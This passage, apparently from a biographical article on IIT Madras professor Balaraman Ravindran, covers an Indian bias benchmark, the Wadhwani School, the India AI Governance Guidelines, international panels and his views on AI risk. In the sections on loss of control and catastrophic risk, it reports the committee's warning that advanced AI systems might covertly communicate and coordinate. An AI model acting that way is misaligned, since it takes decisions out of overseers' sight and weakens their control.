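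A model scores 0 if it chooses each kind half the time and 100 if it always chooses the same kind. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, produced stereotypes for 75% of the disability sentences, which gives a score of 50. The overall score is the average of the five category scores.

| Model | Caste | Religion | Disability | Gender | Socioeconomic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.3 | 1.6 | 33.3 | 3.4 | 12.6 | 11.2 |
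| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 17.4 | 7.7 | 27.3 | 3.8 | 16.7 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.2 | 8.6 | 33.3 | 10.7 | 2.6 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.7 | 1.2 | 25.0 | 32.7 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.0 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 37.1 | 20.4 | 21.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 24.4 | 1.2 | 50.0 | 23.5 | 22.2 | 24.3 |
| Mistral 8B | 25.0 | 6.3 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 28.3 | 24.3 |

Disability has the highest score for five of the seven models, and Santhosh and colleagues call this bias notably persistent. But the test probably had only 24 disability sentences, because the share of stereotypes is a multiple of 1/24 for six of the models. A model that answered 24 sentences at random would score about 16 on average, so Gemma 2's 16.7 is not evidence of bias by itself. Phi's 50 is harder to explain by chance, and all seven models leaned toward the stereotype.

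Five of the models have their lowest score on religion. The researchers suggest that developers have worked harder on it because it is a sensitive subject worldwide. The encoder may also be part of the reason, because it had the most trouble telling stereotypes from anti-stereotypes in this category. If it often confused them, its counts would move toward an even split, which would lower the score regardless of what the models wrote.

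The score also doesn't show the direction of the bias. Llama 3.2 scores 10.7 on gender because it picked anti-stereotypes slightly more often than stereotypes. Bias doesn't simply rise or fall with model size either. Gemma 3, one of the two smallest models, has the lowest overall score, while the small Phi model scores almost as high as Mistral, which has the highest. All seven are small open models from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

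The researchers also used the encoder to build a detector that labels a sentence as a stereotype or an anti-stereotype. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.835, compared with 0.770 without the special training. The biggest gain was on disability, from 0.614 to 0.766. The researchers acknowledge that the dataset may miss biases against people in several groups at once, such as women of a particular caste.

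### The Wadhwani School

IIT Madras announced the school on 30 January 2024, with a gift of 110 crore rupees (about $13 million) from alumnus Sunil Wadhwani. The gift was more than five times what Bosch had planned to spend on RBCDSAI over five years. Wadhwani co-founded the technology companies IGATE and Mastech Digital, and his family foundation already supported a non-profit AI institute for poorer communities. The school aims to become one of the world's top 20 AI schools and to advise the government, according to India Education Diary's *IIT Madras receives endowment of Rs 110 Crore from Mr. Sunil Wadhwani* (2024). The announcement does not specify a ranking or a target date.

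The new department, DSAI, is the university's eighteenth. Before it was created, AI researchers at IIT Madras belonged to other departments. Ravindran wanted people who would "wear Data Science and AI as their primary hat" (AskIITM's *About Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI (WSAI)*).

He expanded on this in *Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI*, an interview with the campus publication T5E. He said the university should stop thinking of AI as an extension of computer science, because AI's pioneers had also come from psychology, philosophy, mathematics and economics. He also said India needed its own tools. By his count, there were only about 6 million Indian web pages, so models trained on the web might leave out Indian culture.

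Ravindran also points out that computer science began inside electrical engineering. He told Shaastra that years after universities had started teaching it separately, some people still wanted it to be part of electrical engineering again.

Sashikumaar Ganesan of the Indian Institute of Science told the same magazine that one department studying machine learning is not enough, because engineers in every field need to know how to use it. He considers spreading AI across all departments more important than teaching it as a separate subject. Ravindran's plan partly addresses this concern, since he wants the school to bring AI researchers together with experts in other fields.

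### Degrees, students and staff

The school's main undergraduate degree is a B.Tech in AI and Data Analytics, which launched in June 2024 with 50 places (IIT Madras, 2024). Students take linear algebra, calculus, optimisation and probability early, with less emphasis on proofs than in ordinary mathematics courses. They learn some physics and chemistry by writing programs that model them. This prepares them to start machine learning in their third semester, while undergraduates in other departments usually wait until the fifth.

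The degree again had 50 places in 2025, so it had about 100 students when the first group finished its second year in 2026. The school also offers an M.Tech, research master's and doctoral degrees, the older dual degree, an online M.Tech in industrial AI and a master's programme for international students.

IIT Madras set up the joint master's with the University of Birmingham in 2022, before the school existed. The course had an intake of 30 students, according to the 2024 announcement. It lasts 18 months, and students can do their research project in India or Britain. Some students in the first group, especially those who had not studied computer science before, worried that employers would value the degree less than an engineering master's. By graduation, almost all of the group had jobs as AI engineers, AI consultants or data scientists.

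DSAI planned to start with 15 full-time faculty members, which AskIITM says would make it the largest AI department at any of the 23 Indian Institutes of Technology. WSAI's *Core-Faculty* now lists 19, including Ravindran. In May 2026 the school and its centres presented about 100 research projects at their annual showcase, according to IIT Madras (2026).

### The other centres and labs

Besides the department, the school listed six centres and two labs in 2026.

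| Centre or lab | Field |
|---|---|
| RBCDSAI | Data science and AI, basic and applied |
| CeRAI | Responsible AI |
| AI4Bharat | Indian language technology |
| Bodhan AI | AI for education |
| Centre for Integrative Biology and Systems Medicine | Biological and clinical data |
| Walmart Centre for Tech Excellence | AI and connected devices for smaller businesses |
| AlphaGrep Quantitative Research Lab | AI in finance |
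| MInT | Transport |

AI4Bharat publishes open datasets, tools and models for speech recognition, translation and other language tasks. Its models cover all 22 languages listed in the Indian constitution, according to AskIITM's *What is the Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI?*. In September 2026, AI4Bharat and Bodhan AI released open models for education that recognise and produce speech, translate, and read text from images (The Week, 2026). Start-ups and government bodies can use them to build teaching software.

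Other people lead some of these projects. Mitesh Khapra, another member of the core faculty, is the principal investigator of Bodhan AI (DT Next), and Raghunathan Rengaswamy leads the Walmart centre. The AlphaGrep lab, which a trading firm funded with 5.65 crore rupees, has four leaders of its own, and Ravindran guides it as head of the school.

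## Government and international roles, and public views

Ravindran began advising regulators in 2017, when he joined a committee on financial and regulatory technology at the Securities and Exchange Board of India, which oversees the country's stock markets. He stayed until 2023. According to IIT Madras' *Professor Balaraman Ravindran*, he also served on a 2018 task force on AI for national security and defence. From 2019 to 2020 he chaired a task force on cybersecurity for AI that the government's Principal Scientific Adviser had set up.

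None of these committees dealt specifically with reinforcement learning. The government was becoming interested in AI when few people in India could advise on it. Sharma cited a 2018 estimate that the country had fewer than 400 AI researchers. By then, Ravindran's research also included finance, and he and a colleague in management studies were using RL to model loan risk.

From 2023, when CeRAI opened, more of his committee work concerned rules for AI. He joined a government advisory group on an AI framework for India, and later a committee on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). From January to July 2025 he served on a Reserve Bank of India committee on the responsible use of AI in finance. Its report proposed seven principles, which his next committee adapted for the whole economy.

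Some biographies describe him as co-chair of a committee on AI in financial markets. IIT Madras lists him as an ordinary member of three finance committees, at the securities board, the Reserve Bank and Atomium, a European institute. The securities board's committee is the closest match by subject, but the title of co-chair may be a mistake.

### The India AI Governance Guidelines

Two committees wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). In 2023 the government set up an advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser. The group formed a sub-committee on AI governance, which included Ravindran, Debjani Ghosh of the government think tank NITI Aayog, and Sharad Sharma of the iSPIRT Foundation. MeitY published the sub-committee's draft in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 responses. In July 2025 the ministry formed a drafting committee, chaired by Ravindran, to review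 the responses and write the final text. The ministry released the Guidelines on 5 November.

IIT Madras lists Ravindran as chairman of the sub-committee from 2023 to 2025 and has no separate entry for the drafting committee, so it has probably combined the two. The government names him as chairman of only the drafting committee.

Ghosh and Sharma also sat on both committees, so three people who had worked on the draft helped judge the objections to it. The text still changed a good deal between January and November, according to the news report *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025). Most of the other members were government officials. The Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025) also lists a lawyer, a policy researcher and a Microsoft scientist, but nobody from a consumer or civil-liberties group.

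The committee called its seven principles "sutras", after the short sayings of Indian philosophy.

| Principle | What it means in the Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Trust is the Foundation | People need to trust the technology, its makers and its regulators, or they will not adopt it |
| People First | Humans keep final control of AI systems as far as possible |
| Innovation over Restraint | Other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before caution |
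| Fairness and Equity | Developers design and test systems so that they do not discriminate, especially against marginalised groups |
| Accountability | Responsibility depends on an organisation's role, the risk of harm and the care it took |
| Understandable by Design | Users and regulators get explanations they can follow, where this is technically feasible |
| Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Systems have safeguards and early warnings, and developers favour smaller models that use fewer resources |

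The third principle favours innovation over restriction, "all other things being equal". A regulator who finds the arguments for and against a restriction evenly balanced should therefore not impose it. The committee gave no method for deciding when the arguments are balanced, so the decision depends heavily on how seriously each regulator takes a given risk.

#### Existing laws and their gaps

The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for the time being. It preferred to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology, and to leave each field to its existing regulator. The Reserve Bank, for example, would handle AI in banking.

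It argued that existing laws already cover many of the harms. Anyone who uses a deepfake to impersonate a person may be breaking the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. A company that trains a model on personal data without consent comes under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. The second example was weaker than it looked because that act, which Parliament had passed two years earlier, still lacked the rules needed to bring it into force.

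The committee also found gaps. The Information Technology Act of 2000 protects "intermediaries" such as telecom companies and search engines from liability for other people's content, as long as they do not modify it. Many AI systems generate or modify content themselves, so the committee thought this protection would probably not apply to them. It wanted an amendment to settle whether the developer, the company that deploys the system, or the user is liable.

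Indian copyright law was another problem, because its exception for research covers only private, non-commercial use and may exclude much AI training. The committee leaned toward allowing developers to mine text and data, with protections for copyright holders, but left the details to another government committee. It also asked for a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, since AI models that analyse medical scans could help people get around it.

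The action plan includes new laws only in its long-term part, but the government moved faster on deepfakes, which the committee said needed immediate action. By February 2026 it had amended its rules for online platforms to cover AI-generated content and shorten the deadlines for removing it, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). These binding rules took about three months to introduce, and the government did not pass a separate AI law.

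#### Voluntary measures and loss of control

Beyond existing law, the committee relied mainly on voluntary measures. Companies would publish reports on the risks of their systems, adopt industry codes and give users a way to complain. In return, the government could offer them public recognition, technical help or access to "sandboxes", controlled settings where they can test new systems with some legal immunity. Regulators could make some of the measures compulsory later.

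The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents. It wanted regulation to follow evidence of real harm, and India had no central record of such harm. Organisations could report incidents without the threat of penalties, and policymakers would learn which risks were appearing in India. But companies may still not report harm if they expect bad publicity or a lawsuit.

The Guidelines list loss of control over AI systems as one of six categories of risk, along with malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, threats to national security and "systemic" risks such as a few companies dominating the market. The committee warned that advanced systems might communicate covertly and coordinate with one another. It recommended that people review important decisions before they take effect. It accepted that this can't work everywhere. In high-speed trading, for example, people are too slow,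 so automatic circuit breakers have to stop the system.

#### The new bodies

The committee recommended a small, permanent AI Governance Group, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) would brief the group on new capabilities, risks and foreign developments. The government's new AI Safety Institute would test systems, draft standards and represent India in the international network of such institutes. Existing regulators would remain responsible for enforcement.

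By mid-2026 the government had set up an AI Governance and Economic Group, apparently the proposed group under a longer name. In 2026 Ravindran joined TPEC, a policy advisory body that supports the group and that his own committee had recommended.

### Reasons and criticism

In a 2026 podcast interview with Nidhi Singh of the think tank Carnegie India, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, Ravindran said the Guidelines were as much about enabling AI as about regulating it, which is why they also cover computing power, data and training. He objected to Singh's description of them as "techno-legal", a term for building legal requirements into software, such as a data-sharing system that releases personal data only when it receives a digital record of consent. He said this technology was not ready to be relied on alone, so India also needed self-regulation, voluntary commitments and incident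 reporting.

Immature safeguards could equally be a reason for stricter rules, so Ravindran's case for voluntary ones depends on what India would lose by waiting. He argued that AI could improve basic health care, education and government services in the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. If AI can give people services they would otherwise lack, delaying it also does harm. The argument is strongest for these services and weaker for uses such as automated hiring, where a company can keep its old method while regulators examine the new one.

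The most common label for the Guidelines was "hands-off", as in the headline *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach*. Jitin Prasada, a minister of state at MeitY, rejected that description. According to the news agency ANI's topic page *India AI Governance Guidelines*, he said the Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI and take a proportionate approach based on risk and evidence.

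Prasada was right that the committee wanted more safeguards where the risk is higher, and it recommended requiring human oversight in sensitive sectors. But the Guidelines are not law and cannot forbid a company from deploying a system. They advise regulators to avoid compulsory approvals and licences unless necessary. Until a regulator acts, a company with a risky new system is subject only to existing laws.

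### The India AI Impact Summit

India hosted the fourth in a series of international AI summits in February 2026. Ravindran chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. Its members were countries and international organisations, not companies. He told Singh that the co-chairs never disagreed about the substance of what the group should produce, only about mechanisms and wording.

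The group produced a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed. It lists the issues a national AI policy should address without prescribing how. Ravindran said almost none of the countries would have supported a prescriptive text. The endorsements are therefore evidence of agreement on the issues more than on specific policies. Ravindran offered India's own Guidelines as an example of how a country might fill in the details.

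The group also designed the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of safety tests, datasets and good practice for countries with few resources. CeRAI had held a meeting on a similar idea two months earlier. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia supported the Commons, according to Ravindran, but the group did not raise enough money for it to develop new tools. The Commons would instead begin by collecting existing ones. It had still not opened in June 2026.

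Critics complained that the summit had moved away from safety, the main subject of the first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Trisha Ray, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, liked India's focus on useful applications but warned that these applications could fail the people they were meant to help unless safety was part of the design. She gave the example of a forecasting system for small farmers. Its designers may train it to minimise errors, but a farmer would be safer with a hesitant forecast than with a confident one that turns out wrong.

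Critics thought that access to AI had displaced safety at the summit. Ravindran replied that more than 60% of its events dealt with safety and related matters. This does not settle the argument, because the figure was his own estimate and included events on access. His better reply was that safety means something different in countries that are just starting to rely on AI for basic services, and that these countries lack the tests to check whether AI works for them. Ray had a similar concern.

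### Two international scientific panels

Since 2024 Ravindran has represented India on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio leads the scientists who write it. IIT Madras still lists the report under its original British title, "State of the Science".

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a separate body with 40 members. The General Assembly created it by resolution in August 2025, according to Careers360's *IIT Madras appoints B Ravindran to UN's Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). Under the resolution, the Secretary-General recommends members after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. The panel assesses existing research and reports on it once a year, but does not prescribe policy.

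When IIT Madras announced his appointment in February 2026, Ravindran said he was honoured to represent India and to be the voice of the Global South. UN panel members formally serve in their personal capacity, but he does represent his government on the Safety Report's panel.

In September 2026, he told Warrier that the UN panel aims to tell policymakers what the scientific evidence shows, while avoiding fear-mongering and hypotheses. This standard suits questions such as how AI affects employment, where researchers can collect data. It is harder to apply to a disaster that has never happened, because the evidence would be indirect until it was too late. The other 39 members may see the task differently.

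In 2024 Ravindran joined a panel of experts for the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. That body recommended ways to govern AI and finished its work before the scientific panel existed.

### Views on AI's prospects

In 2018 Ravindran told Sharma that AI was a bubble that had to burst. He thought a few breakthroughs, beginning with image recognition in 2012, had set off a gold rush. He agreed with Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher who had compared machine learning to alchemy. Ravindran said that alchemy had produced useful dyes and advances in metalworking, but that its success had delayed true science. In his view, AI was likewise solving immediate problems while holding back a real understanding of intelligence.

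He nevertheless expected human-level AI in his lifetime or within 40 years, by about 2058. He said that machines at the time lacked the intelligence of a two-year-old but were already better than people at certain tasks, and he expected the number of such tasks to grow.

By December 2025 he had changed his mind about the bubble. In an interview with Shobha Warrier (2025), *'TCS Hiring 2 Bus Loads Of Kids Every Year Won't Happen'*, he said there was no way it would completely burst. Earlier booms had ended in "AI winters", when funding dried up for years. He argued that this time AI was already delivering value in many areas, such as search and coding, so a disappointment in one would not bring down the rest.

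He had become less confident about human-level AI, although the technology had advanced enormously. He expected better models in the coming decades but was not fully convinced that they would match people at everything. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since the second gives no date. He had also come to doubt the goal. He wanted a variety of systems that are good at different things, as people are, and saw little extra value in a single superintelligent one. He thought the leading companies' current methods were not the best route to superintelligence and would fall short of the hype.

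Six months later, he told Singh that the risks from the most advanced models had changed in ways that would have seemed speculative a year earlier, and that the rules would have to keep up. This is hard to reconcile with the view that frontier AI is mostly hype. In September 2026 he was still asking what economic value superintelligence would have, which is a separate question from whether it can be built.

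### Catastrophic risk

Ravindran accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe if people give it too much power. In December 2025 he said, as an example, that nobody would let an automated system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. He said that giving any such system full control risks disaster, that the risk is higher with AI, and that people should never give up control where the stakes are high. He was also frightened by how readily people form emotional bonds with chatbots because they read empathy into words generated by an algorithm.

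He is much more sceptical of the idea that AI will wipe out humanity. In Warrier (2026), *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'*, he said there was no "clean path" from AI development to human extermination, because people would have to make a long series of decisions before anything happened in the real world, and could stop at each one. He thought governments should set the legal limits and make clear who is liable, while companies develop the technology to enforce those limits.

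The main question is whether people will really be making those decisions. His committee had warned that AI systems might coordinate covertly, and had accepted that some already act too fast for human oversight. Competition may also push companies to hand over control gradually, without any single decision looking dangerous. Ravindran takes this last problem seriously, and told Warrier that his biggest fear was that people would rush to deploy AI before it was ready.

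In the same interview, he called it fear-mongering to say that AI has only scary outcomes. He blamed the West, which he said wanted to frighten other countries away from AI to keep its lead. This might explain some warnings from companies that sell AI, but not those of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who resigned from Google in 2023 and has kept warning about AI. A warning could also be true even if the company giving it had a commercial motive.

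### Jobs and India's needs

In December 2025 Ravindran predicted that India's software companies would stop hiring on their old scale. He said the country could no longer expect 400,000 to 500,000 computer science graduates to find jobs in them, and that Tata Consultancy Services would no longer hire two busloads of students from a campus every year. He expected programming to survive, with more emphasis on structuring programs and leading projects, and thought small firms would be able to do work that once required a very large company.

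He also expected new kinds of work to appear, just as TikTok had given perhaps a couple of million Indians a living. That example shows that technology can create unforeseen jobs, but not that it will create enough of them or that displaced workers will get them. Ravindran worried most about workers in their forties, who would have to retrain but were not senior enough to be indispensable. He thought his own profession was also under threat, because students can now ask an AI model about any subject.

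By June 2026 Ravindran was putting more emphasis on measuring AI use. Leading AI companies had promised at the summit to publish data on how people use their systems, although two declined to sign. He told Singh that a government needs such data before it can judge how jobs in its country will change. He expected short-term disruption, then a new balance.

His view of what India lacks has also shifted. In 2018 he stressed the lack of data, because Google, Microsoft and IBM could work on problems that Indian academics could not. In 2025 he told Warrier that AI already had 95% of the capability needed to help every student in the country, and that the money should go into engineering and connecting places that networks do not yet reach. CeRAI's 2026 paper on frugal AI follows the same reasoning.

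But he is also concerned that two countries control the most capable models, and he has suggested that India may need to discuss access with their governments rather than the companies. If existing AI is nearly good enough for India's schools, losing access to the newest models would do little harm there. It would matter more in areas such as cybersecurity, where an attacker might have a better model than the defender.
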